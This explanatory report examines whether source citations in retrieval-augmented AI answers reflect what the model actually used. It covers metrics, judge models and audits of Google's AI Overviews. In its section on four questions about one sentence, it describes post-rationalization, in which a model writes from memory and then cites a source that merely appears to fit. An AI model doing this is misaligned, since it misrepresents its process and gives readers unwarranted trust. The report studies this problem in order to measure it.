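# The faithfulness of source citations in retrieval-augmented answers, and when users can trust them

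## What does a citation in an AI answer tell the reader?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives documents fetched for a question and writes its answer with them in view. AI search engines and many chat assistants work this way. Most also attach citations, which are numbers or links beside a phrase or sentence that lead to a web page or file. Readers treat a citation both as a place to check the sentence and as an account of where the model got it. A citation that is good for one purpose may be worthless for the other.

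### From question to marker

A retrieval-augmented system begins by searching for text relevant to the user's question. *Basic RAG*, a tutorial from Cohere, a company that sells language models, demonstrates this with a Wikipedia article about the film *Dune: Part Two* and a question about who wrote, directed and produced it. A program cuts the article's roughly 6,265 words into 115 chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The same model turns the question into a vector. The program then compares the question's vector q with each chunk's vector d using cosine similarity, q·d / (‖q‖‖d‖), which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls towards 0 as they have less in common. The top score, 0.77, went to a chunk that lists the film's producers. The program keeps the ten best chunks, and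 another model may re-order them. The best of these go into the language model's input with the question.

The model doesn't receive the rest of the library, but it can also use what it learned in training. Here, "model memory" means whatever a model can state without a retrieved document. Cohere chose the *Dune* article because it was too recent to be in the training data, so the model could not have memorized it. Most questions don't rule out memory this way. A model asked about penguins, for example, can draw on both the documents and its memory.

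In an example from Cohere's *RAG Citations*, a model receives a question about penguins and two one-line documents. One reads "Emperor penguins are the tallest," and the other states that emperor penguins live only in Antarctica. Neither document answers the question alone, so the model combines them and answers that the tallest penguins are emperor penguins, which live only in Antarctica. The system returns a list of citations with the answer. Each citation records where a passage in the answer starts and ends, its text, and the document it points to. "Emperor penguins" points to the document about height, and "Antarctica" points to the one about habitat.

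Commercial systems add more steps. With Anthropic's search tool, the Claude model decides when to search, may search several times, and then writes a response that cites sources. Google describes a "query fan-out" in its AI search. Given a question about a weedy lawn, the model generates further queries about herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention, and the system fetches pages for all of them. Google's programming interface gives developers the links between text segments and web sources as data, and the developers choose how to display them as citations.

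A citation marker covers only the words it is attached to, which may not be the ones that answer the user's question. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a user who asks how long a character named Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has citations on the word "novel" and on the title, which the user already knew, but none on the length of the coma, which it gives as three months.

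### Where the marker comes from

In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out that standard RAG has no built-in attribution, so developers have to add it. How they add it limits what a citation can tell the reader.

Citation methods are usually divided by timing. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) distinguish generation-time citation, in which the model writes the text and its citation markers in one pass, from post-hoc citation, in which a second pass adds or checks citations after the text is drafted. But for a reader who wants to know what the model used, timing matters less than what the second pass examines.

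Citations in AI answers are often added after the answer is written, by searching for the page that best matches each finished sentence. If one model took a fact from a retrieved page and another recalled it from training, but both wrote the same sentence, the search would return the same page for both. The reader therefore can't tell from the citation where the model got the fact. Even if the cited page is the one the first model read, the match is a coincidence. Wallat and colleagues call such citations "unfaithful to the model by design", even when the model read retrieved documents before answering. The cited page can still be excellent evidence for the sentence.

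A page linked in an AI answer may not have been used to generate it. In May 2024, the Gemini app had a double-check button that ran a Google search on statements the app had already written and highlighted in green those for which it found similar content. Google warned that the link was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response". The button is no longer on the help page. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* now describes links that "may include content that is related to parts of Gemini's response". For AI search results, *AI features and your website* explains that Google's models identify more supporting pages while responses are being generated, so a linked page may not have been an input to the answer.

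A second pass can also work without a new search. In Cohere's default setting, "accurate", the model finishes its answer and then cites the documents it already had. The alternative, "fast", puts citations inline as the text appears. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes how some researchers trace sources after the fact from the model's internal signals. They examine hidden states, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes each word, or attention patterns, which record how strongly each word draws on earlier ones. This is also called post-hoc in papers, but it examines the model's own computation, so it could in principle provide evidence of what the model used, which a search on the finished sentence cannot.

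When a model writes its own citation markers from documents in its input, the reader can infer at least that the model had the cited document. This is an advantage over citations added by a later search, which may point to pages the model never received and so could not have used. But a marker is more text from the same model, and nothing in the mechanism ensures that the model used the document it cites. Wallat and colleagues conclude that citations of this sort may reflect the model's actual process but come with no guarantee. Cohere makes a stronger claim in its documentation, that its citations show which words in the documents "were used to generate the final answer" and that in the fast setting they appear "at the exact moment the model uses a particular piece of external context".

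Of the surveyed approaches that use outside evidence, Schreieder and colleagues found that 58% retrieve it before writing, 18% look for it after the text is written, 20% use documents the user supplies, and 4% retrieve it while writing. These are shares of research papers and may not reflect how common each method is in products. A numbered citation looks the same on screen whichever method produced it.

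### Four questions about one sentence

Wallat and colleagues use a deliberately simple example to separate the issues. A user asks for the capital of Germany, and the system retrieves two documents. Document 1 states that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and Document 2 states that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites both.

One can ask four things about that sentence and either of its citations. Is the sentence true? Does the source support it, meaning that the source, read on its own, backs the claim? Did the model use the source in producing it? And does the citation look convincing to a reader? The answers come apart in almost every combination:

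| What happened | True? | Supported? | Used? | Convincing once opened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model took the fact from document 1 and cites it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model answered from memory and cites document 1 because it agrees | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model answered from memory and cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" is in it | Yes | No | No | No |
| The model picked up the name "Berlin" from document 2 and cites it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
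| The model took "Bonn" from an outdated guidebook and cites it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, to a reader who does not know better |

The guidebook is not in their example, but they do make the point that a wrong answer can have a correct citation when the cited document is itself wrong.

The second row shows what Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization, in which the model produces a claim without relying on a source and then cites one that appears to fit. They describe the citation as right for the wrong reason. The sentence is true and the source supports it, and the answer looks identical to the one in the row above. A reader who opens document 1 can check whether it supports the sentence and, with some outside knowledge, whether the sentence is true. But the reader can't tell from either text whether the model used the document, because that depends on the model's computation.

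Whether a citation is convincing depends on how far the reader checks it. Someone who never clicks sees the same kind of marker in all five rows, so the nightlife page looks as good as the other page.

In this report, a citation is faithful if it passes both middle tests, meaning that the source supports the claim and the model relied on the source, so that it affected what the model wrote. The fourth row fails the test of support, and the second row fails the test of use.

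### Faithfulness and plausibility

The distinction between use and appearance comes from earlier work on explaining AI systems in general. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define an explanation's plausibility as how convincing it is to humans, and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. They describe a system with an extra component that learns to write explanations by imitating human-written ones. Its explanations will tend to sound right, but nothing ties them to how the system reached its decision.

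They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the program reasoned. If it does not, a persuasive explanation is worse than a clumsy one, because the judge has less reason to doubt it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure whether an explanation is faithful. If people could tell how the model reasoned, they would not need the explanation, so when they rate one they are rating its plausibility. By the same logic, a panel of readers who approve of a set of citations has not shown that the model used the sources. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when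 its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to make better decisions from the highlights, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Whether citations are useful to readers therefore has to be tested separately from whether they are faithful or plausible.

They also doubt that any explanation of a complex model can be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They ask researchers to measure the degree of faithfulness for a given task or kind of input. This seems right for citations, because a model may take a date from a page and the rest of the sentence from memory, and so use the source only in part.

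In the evaluation toolkits that developers use to test RAG systems, "faithfulness" usually has another sense: whether the retrieved text supports the answer. Ragas' *Faithfulness* score, for instance, is the number of claims in an answer that the retrieved text supports, divided by the total number of claims in the answer. An answer that gives Einstein's birthplace correctly and his birthday wrongly scores 1/2. Databricks and Fiddler's *RAGFaithfulness* use the word in the same way, as do some research papers, which call it "answer faithfulness".

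Support is reasonable to measure, but calling it "faithfulness" can mislead readers. Red Hat's product documentation, *AutoRAG evaluation metrics*, interprets a high score to mean that the answer comes from the retrieved documents, "not from the model's training data". The score cannot show that. In the Berlin case, the retrieved text supports the answer whether or not the model used it, so the score is 1 either way. The score is also 1 if the model cites only the nightlife page, because the toolkit compares the claim with everything the system retrieved and does not check which document the citation marker points to. An unvetted entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives the formula for support but credits the metric with showing whether explanations reflect "the true factors behind model outputs", which is a different measurement.

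From here on, "support" means the relation between a source and a claim. "Faithful" always includes use, whatever a toolkit may call its score.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The terms for how citations affect readers come mostly from research on autopilots and factory controllers. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the machine's output or acting on it. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. An operator may trust a device but leave it off because switching it on takes too long, and a student with ten minutes to a deadline may copy an answer they half disbelieve. So a questionnaire about how credible an answer seems measures trust, a count of how often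 people act on it measures reliance, and a finding about one does not automatically hold for the other.

Both can be too high or too low. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, and distrust leads to disuse. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how much a person's trust changes with differences in capability, and specificity, which is how closely it is tied to particular functions or moments instead of the whole system. A reader whose trust is specific might trust an assistant on film credits and check it on drug doses.

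A reader's trust can be calibrated on average without helping them catch errors. If a system is right nine times in ten, a reader who knows this and gives every answer 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated on average, but if they accept every answer, they also accept every error. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones. To do that, the reader needs a sign that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and citations are supposed to provide it.

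Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust is always trust in something definite, which they call a contract, and that the contract should be explicit. A reader who trusts a citation may be trusting that the page supports the sentence or that the sentence came from the page, and a system can fulfill one of these contracts without fulfilling the other.

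They call trust warranted only if it comes from the system's actual ability to keep the contract, so that making the system worse would lower the trust. They contrast this with trust that comes from a polished interface, which would stay just as high if the system's predictions got worse. Citation markers can have the same effect as a polished interface. If readers believe an answer more because it has citation numbers, and would go on believing it if the cited pages stopped supporting the text, their trust is unwarranted, even when the answer happens to be right.

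They illustrate trust in a reasoning process with a doctor who cites respectable studies. The patient doesn't have to understand the studies, only to see that they are respectable and match what the doctor claims. But in their view, this kind of trust also requires the patient to understand how the doctor actually reasoned. Checking the studies can't show this, because a doctor who made the diagnosis out of habit and looked up the studies afterwards would also pass the check.

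## How is it measured whether a source supports the answer?

Wallat and colleagues note that most research on citations has measured whether the source supports the answer, and very little has measured whether the model used the source. One reason is probably that testing support requires no access to the model. But two research groups can score the same answer very differently, depending on how they divide it into claims and who judges those claims.

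### The "according to" test

Human judges usually apply the standard from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement s is "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source. The test concerns only what the source conveys.

A sentence has to make sense on its own before an annotator can apply the test. In their example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, learns that it was *Wonderwall Music*, and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system answers, "He was 25 years old." No source can support that sentence alone, because "he" could be anyone. Replacing "he" with "George Harrison" isn't enough, because his age depends on the date. The annotator has to read the sentence as "George Harrison was 25 years old when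 *Wonderwall Music* came out." A paragraph with his date of birth and the album's release date supports that claim, although the annotator has to calculate his age from them.

Rashkin and colleagues split the evaluation into two stages. Annotators first read the answer without the source and say whether they can interpret all of it. They then see the source and judge whether it supports everything in the answer. Hiding the source at first was crucial because it kept annotators strict about vague wording. An answer fails if it changes a small detail, leaves out important context or uses misleading wording.

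Across four datasets, pairs of trained annotators agreed on support judgements 88% to 92% of the time. They agreed less often with two of the researchers, who discussed each case at length; the rate was 86% on news summaries and 78% on answers to questions. The annotators tended to be more lenient where the wording was vague. Since careful people disagree on perhaps one case in ten, an automatic judge can't be expected to match any one of them perfectly.

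The same experiments also show that a document can support an answer even when the model didn't use it. Rashkin and colleagues included models that answered without receiving the document. Of these models' interpretable answers, 22% to 25% were still attributable to it, compared with 87% to 88% for similar models that did receive it.

### Recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) turned the "according to" test into two scores and used them to audit four commercial products in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. A system that cited a supporting page for every statement, along with many irrelevant ones, would have high recall and very low precision.

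Citation recall covers every statement about the outside world, even an obvious one such as "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. Annotators leave out questions to the user and the system's remarks about itself.

Suppose an assistant writes four sentences about emperor penguins, with three citations:

| Sentence | Cited page | What the page contains |
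|---|---|---|
| Emperor penguins are the tallest penguins. | A | States this |
| They live only in Antarctica. | B | States this |
| They eat fish and dive deeper than 500 metres. | C | Mentions the fish but not the dives |
| The males incubate the eggs. | None | |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 2/4, or 0.50. Two of the three citations support their sentences, so precision is 2/3, or 0.67. The last sentence is true but has no citation, so it lowers recall and leaves precision unchanged. Liu and colleagues also combine the two scores into their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.57 here.

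Page C gets no credit for covering half a sentence. But Liu and colleagues do count a partly supporting citation as correct if the sentence's citations together support it fully and none of them does so alone. For example, if a sentence names two health benefits of cycling, and one page covers the heart while the other covers cholesterol, both citations count. This avoids penalizing a system for combining sources.

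Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated both scores in a benchmark called ALCE. According to Schreieder and colleagues, nine later studies reused it, and only one other benchmark in the field had been reused at all. ALCE replaces the annotator with an entailment classifier, a model trained to decide whether one text implies another. A sentence has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and the classifier labels it as implied by all its cited passages joined together, and 0 otherwise. A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if, according to the classifier, its passage alone does not imply the sentence but the other cited passages together do.

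ALCE would give the penguin answer the same scores as Liu's method if the classifier made no mistakes. The two methods differ when citations that each support only part of a sentence overlap. If the cycling sentence also cited a second page on cholesterol, bringing it to three citations, Liu's rule would count all three and precision would be 3/3. ALCE would treat both cholesterol pages as irrelevant, because either could be dropped without losing support, so precision would be 1/3. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm overlooks partial support. When they asked people to check the scores, they used a third rule, which credits any citation that at least partly supports a fully supported sentence.

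A smaller difference is that ALCE includes every sentence in the denominator of recall. "I'm happy to help" therefore counts as an unsupported statement, whereas Liu's annotators would remove it.

Gao and colleagues used ALCE to compare ways of adding citations. On one set of factual questions, ChatGPT's citation recall was 73.6% when it was given five retrieved passages to write its answer from. When it answered from memory and a program then matched a passage to each sentence, recall fell to 26.7%, although the answers were almost as accurate. Many of the sentences written from memory were correct but did not resemble any passage the program could find.

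An answer can get high citation scores without being useful. In ALCE, a system can get nearly perfect citation scores by copying the first passage it retrieves and citing it, which is why the benchmark also scores fluency and correctness.

### One answer, several scores

The third penguin sentence makes two claims, and it earns no credit in the sentence score even though page C supports one of them. Many evaluators avoid this by splitting answers into atomic claims, which are single factual assertions that can be checked separately. The Ragas score and similar scores in other toolkits work this way. The penguin answer contains five atomic claims, and the pages cited for them support three.

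The choice of unit is only one of several. Suppose that page A also gives the depth of the dives, and that the system retrieved a page about the eggs but did not cite it. The same answer can then have any of these scores for the share of its content that has support:

| How the evaluator scores it | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences, each against its own citation | 2/4 | 0.50 |
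| The same, with half credit for partial support | 2.5/4 | 0.63 |
| The same, leaving out the uncited sentence | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| The same, also leaving out page C because it would not load | 2/2 | 1.00 |
| Atomic claims, each against its own citation | 3/5 | 0.60 |
| Atomic claims, each against any cited page | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| Atomic claims, each against everything retrieved | 5/5 | 1.00 |

(The fourth row omits both sentences and gives no credit for partial support, as does the third.)

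Long sentences can be judged more fairly when they are split into atomic claims, but Liu and colleagues judged whole sentences because linguists have no clear definition of a claim. A program that splits answers may also drop a claim or change its meaning by breaking it up. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole summaries, because two statements can each be faithful to an article and still mislead when combined, for example by putting events in the wrong order.

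The measured support rate depends heavily on how partial support is counted. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has compared RAG systems on citation support since 2024. Its assessors label each pair of a sentence and a cited passage as full, partial or no support, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports 6,742 such judgements made by people from scratch, of which 41% were full support and 25% partial support. The support rate is therefore 41% if partial support gets no credit, 53% at half credit and 65% at full credit.

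To save money, the TREC assessors read only the first passage cited for each sentence, even though systems could cite up to 20. A sentence that draws on two passages therefore gets at most partial support, unless the first passage covers all of it. Toolkits like Ragas instead use everything the system retrieved, which is reasonable for a developer checking for made-up claims. But a user who clicks on a citation marker lands on one page, and needs a score for that page to know what to expect there.

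Evaluators also have to decide what to do with pages they can't read. Rashkin and colleagues let annotators flag garbled or unusable items and excluded them, which removed up to 8.5% of the items for one model. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, score whether a link works separately from whether the page supports the claim. Leaving out unreadable pages means assuming that they support their claims about as often as the rest. Readers can't check these pages either, so counting them as failures seems more accurate from their point of view.

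A system can score well on precision even if it leaves many sentences uncited. One system in TREC 2024 had a weighted precision of 0.70 and a weighted recall of 0.45. Since the assessors read one passage per sentence, the two scores would have been identical if every sentence had a citation. Trivial citations can also inflate precision. In the example of Gabby's coma, all five markers could be correct, giving a precision of 5/5, even though the length of the coma had no source. Wallat and colleagues warn that averaging over citations like these can heavily skew the results.

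### Entailment classifiers and judge models

Human evaluation is slow (Liu's annotators needed about four minutes for each response), so most evaluators now use a model for some or all of the judging. Gao and colleagues compared ALCE's classifier with human annotators and found that its labels matched theirs 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision.

Raw agreement can mislead when most items have the same correct label. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) provides an example, although it concerns whether cited works exist, not whether they support a claim. In a check of 50 citations, an automatic pipeline with a judge model was right 96% of the time. But 88% of the citations were real, so a program that always answered "real" would have scored 88%, and the difference was too small to rule out chance. On a larger and harder sample, the pipeline scored 72% and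 the trivial program 55%. This result is much better evidence that the pipeline works, even though its score was lower.

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two judges for chance. It is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa between ALCE's classifier and human judges was 0.70 for citation recall and 0.53 for citation precision.

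Gao and colleagues also found that the classifier's scores became less accurate when a system used them to choose its answers. For ordinary ChatGPT answers, recall was 75.3% when scored by the classifier and 74.7% when scored by humans. When the system wrote four answers to each question and kept the one the classifier scored highest, the classifier's recall score rose to 83.9%, but the human score rose only to 79.3%. Some of the apparent gain came from picking answers on which the classifier was wrong.

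A judge model is usually a general language model instructed to read a claim and a source and return a label. In TREC 2024, GPT-4o's label matched the human assessors' label 56% of the time, with three labels to choose from. GPT-4o assigned "no support" in 18% of cases, compared with 35% for the assessors, and often assigned "partial support" where they chose "no support". When assessors could see GPT-4o's label before deciding, agreement rose to 72%, though some of that rise may come from assessors deferring to it.

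When GPT-4o and the human assessors disagreed, it isn't clear that the assessors were right. Thakur and colleagues asked another person to judge 537 of the disputed cases afresh. For cases from the first condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. Some assessors had missed a supporting statement in the middle of a passage. Others appeared to rely on what they already knew about the topic and marked sentences as fully supported when the passage didn't back them up.

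More recent judges have done better, at least on some tasks:

- *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compares three judge models with two annotators, on samples with roughly equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. The judges agreed with one annotator 90% to 95% of the time and with the other 80% to 90%. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the second of these annotators accepted, while Grok 4.1 Fast mostly erred by accepting too much.
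- In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a small model, GPT-4o-mini, had a kappa of 0.79 to 0.88 with the majority of three annotators. This covers five kinds of classification related to citations, so it is not a pure measure of support.
- In *GANDR* (2026), a tool that checks atomic claims in legal answers caught 87.5% of the claims that two law-trained annotators thought needed attention, and 80% of its flags were justified. It was much worse at saying what was wrong. With four labels to choose from, it matched the annotators 46% of the time, a kappa of 0.28. The annotators worked from the tool's own list of claims, so the check could not reveal claims that the tool had dropped.

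Leung and colleagues built a harder test by altering about 60% of the claims in a long report on 25 topics, so that the cited page supported only 18% of the final 624. One altered claim calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. Because the page is on the right topic, a careless judge would accept the citation. Eight judge models were compared with the correct labels for support, and their kappas ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but the differences were within the margin of error, and cheap models did about as well as expensive ones. The correct labels came from a panel of six models, with a person reviewing every decision and settling disputes. Two of the eight judges were also on that panel, which may have helped them a little.

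Language-model judges are more reliable for comparing systems than for checking a single answer. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that an open-weight judge, GPT-OSS 120B, ranked systems in much the same order as human assessors, but its scores for individual questions were noisier. Averaging over many questions cancels out random errors, but not a judge's tendency to be too lenient or too strict.

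### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Researchers can correct the average for that tendency if they know the judge's error rates. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Sensitivity is the share of supporting citations that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupporting citations that it rejects. Leung and colleagues report the false negative rate, which is one minus sensitivity, and the false positive rate, which is one minus specificity.

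The citations that a judge accepts are a mixture of good ones it got right and bad ones it got wrong:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 finds that 50% of citations support their claims, the estimated true rate is (0.50 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. The true rate is higher than the reported one because the judge is strict. With a lenient judge, whose sensitivity is 0.95 and specificity is 0.80, the same 50% gives an estimate of 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a study reports only its judge's overall accuracy. Leung and colleagues make a similar complaint about F1, a common summary of accuracy, after finding that judges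 with similar F1 scores made quite different kinds of errors.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. If the sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95 were each estimated from 100 human-labelled citations, the 95% margin of error on the corrected rate would be about 7 percentage points, no matter how many answers the judge had scored. The error rates also have to be measured on material similar to what the judge is scoring, because rates measured on deliberately altered claims may not hold for a search engine's ordinary mistakes. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge is no better than guessing, and the correction can't be calculated because the formula divides by zero.

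Correcting the average does not make individual verdicts more accurate. With the strict judge above, 96% of the citations it accepts support their claims, but so do 24% of those it rejects. In TREC 2024, GPT-4o rated 46% of pairs as fully supported, while the assessors rated 41% that way. Measured against the assessors' labels, GPT-4o missed about a quarter of the fully supported pairs and wrongly rated about a quarter of the rest as fully supported. The totals were close because these errors largely cancelled out.

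The formula also relies on the human labels being correct. If the TREC assessors were too strict, as the second reading of the disputed cases suggests, adjusting GPT-4o's figure to match theirs would make it less accurate.

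## How often do the cited sources support the answers people get?

In published audits, the share of an AI answer that its citations support ranges from 7% to 89%. The figures vary partly because the systems differ and partly because the auditors counted differently. In 2026, two audits of the same Google product produced figures of 89% and 47%.

### An early audit

Liu and colleagues collected answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. They sent each engine 1,450 queries, including past Google searches, essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, and newly posted Reddit questions. They used new Reddit questions because an engine could have found the thread for an older one and copied its answers. They excluded ChatGPT and Google's Bard because neither gave in-line citations yet.

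On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. One answer credited the James Webb Space Telescope with "the first direct image of an exoplanet" and cited a NASA page. According to that page, researchers had used the telescope to confirm that an exoplanet exists, which is a different achievement. A reader who doesn't already know what the telescope has discovered is unlikely to notice the difference.

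Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suspected this was because some engines copied or closely paraphrased web pages. Copied text usually matches its source, but it often doesn't address the question. The audit covered only four engines, so the correlation is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Google's AI Overviews on trending searches

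An AI Overview is a summary with citations that Google shows above its ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 queries that were trending in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google returned an overview for 7,583 of them (13.7%). It did so for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions, compared with 9.5% of other queries.

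A judge model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 atomic claims. It then compared each claim with the text of every page that the overview cited, and chose one of five labels:

| Label | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear: a cited page states the claim | 84.61% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vague: the pages support it only loosely | 4.36% | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. (one page gives that time for the 2025 ceremony) |
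| Ambiguous: the pages conflict | 1.39% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page has 2023, another 2024) |
| Incorrect: a cited page contradicts it | 2.66% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (a page explains that it loops around without entering orbit) |
| Omitted: no cited page mentions it | 6.98% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |

Xu and colleagues count both clear and vague claims as supported, which leaves 11.0% unsupported. Including vague claims seems generous, since in the Oscars example a page about last year's ceremony would probably fail the "according to" test. Counting vague claims as unsupported would raise the rate to 15.4%.

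The unsupported claims were spread over many overviews. Only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim, but just 2.7% had support for fewer than half of their claims.

The 11.0% unsupported rate may be too high, because the crawler did not read pages on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and similar platforms, which made up 14% of the citations. About 60% of the incorrect and omitted claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If the unread pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%, but this counts some claims as supported even though another cited page contradicts them. If the unread pages supported only the omitted claims, the rate would be about 6.7%.

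Live data caused a different problem. Only 48% of claims on climate topics were supported, mostly because many of the queries were about the weather. Google takes current temperatures and forecasts from a data feed, and the cited weather page had often changed by the time the crawler fetched it hours or days later. Queries about school closures had the same problem on a smaller scale. After Xu and colleagues excluded the real-time queries in three other affected topics, support rates were between 86% and 95% for every topic except climate.

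The 11.0% figure could also be too low. Two people checked 100 of the judge model's labels and agreed with 98, and in both errors the model had overrated the support. But the sample contained 20 labels of each kind, so it included only 20 "clear" labels, although 85% of all claims were labeled "clear". Each of those 20 therefore stands for about 4% of all claims, and finding even one or two unsupported would have raised the estimated rate by several points. The model also failed to extract about 17% of the facts in a sample of overviews, so the audit didn't test those facts.

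### The same product on health questions

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AI Overviews on 3,611 health questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians list what a good answer to each question should contain and avoid. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

Google attaches citations to whole paragraphs or bullet points, so Agnoli and colleagues treated each of these blocks as one statement. They sorted 24,060 statements as follows:

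| Kind of statement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited, and possible to score | 12,175 | 50.6% |
| Factual, but with no citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Cited, but unresolved because a page was unreadable | 2,618 | 10.9% |
| Headings and conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |

The open-source classifier HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the statements it could score. One failure occurred when a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages did.

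HallOumi was stricter than human coders. On 100 statements that both judged, its sensitivity was 76.1% and its specificity 90.9%. Correcting for these error rates with the formula from the previous section raises the estimate to 56.7%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the error rates come from only 100 statements.

The handling of unreadable pages slightly favours Google. A statement that cited one readable and one unreadable page counted as supported if the readable page backed it, but was left out of the calculation if the readable page did not. Before the correction for HallOumi's errors, the support rate would be 39% if none of the unresolved statements were supported and 56% if all of them were.

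The 47.1% and 56.7% figures both exclude factual statements with no citation. If these count as failures, as they do in Liu's citation recall, the corrected support rate drops to about 40%. On high-risk questions, where a bad answer could do more harm, 17.6% of overviews had no citations at all, compared with 6.4% on low-risk questions.

### Why the two audits disagree

The two audits differ in almost every choice that affects the score:

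| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches, often about sport | Health questions, 44 words long on average |
| Unit | Atomic claim | Paragraph or bullet point |
| Pages that can support it | Any page the overview cites | Only the pages cited for that block |
| Facts with no citation of their own | Checked against all the cited pages | Left out of the support rate |
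| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi |
| Support rate | 89.0% | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder, which is probably part of the explanation, but their own results show only a small effect of difficulty. Support was 52.2% on the questions with the shortest physician checklists and 46.3% on those with the longest. It was 49.9% when they kept only single questions of 44 words or fewer. The focus on health can't explain the gap, because health was the best-supported topic in the audit by Xu and colleagues, at 94.8%, although that figure comes from at most 74 overviews.

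Agnoli and colleagues also mention a test of AI Overviews that *The New York Times* featured in April 2026. Oumi, the developer of HallOumi, ran the test with the same classifier and found that 67% of what it checked had support. Results from the same classifier can therefore differ by 20 points when the questions and other parts of the test change.

The choice of pages to check a claim against probably matters a lot. A typical overview in the audit by Xu and colleagues cited eight pages, and a claim passed if any of them supported it. Agnoli and colleagues would fail the same claim if the supporting page was cited for a different paragraph.

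The unit being checked can make the test harder or easier. HallOumi splits a page into passages of about a thousand words and looks for a single passage that supports the whole sentence. A sentence that combines facts from three pages would tend to fail, even though each fact would pass as an atomic claim. If 89% of facts have support and failures are independent, only about 70% of sentences with three facts have support for all three. Checking by block makes the test easier, because a block passes if half of its factual sentences do.

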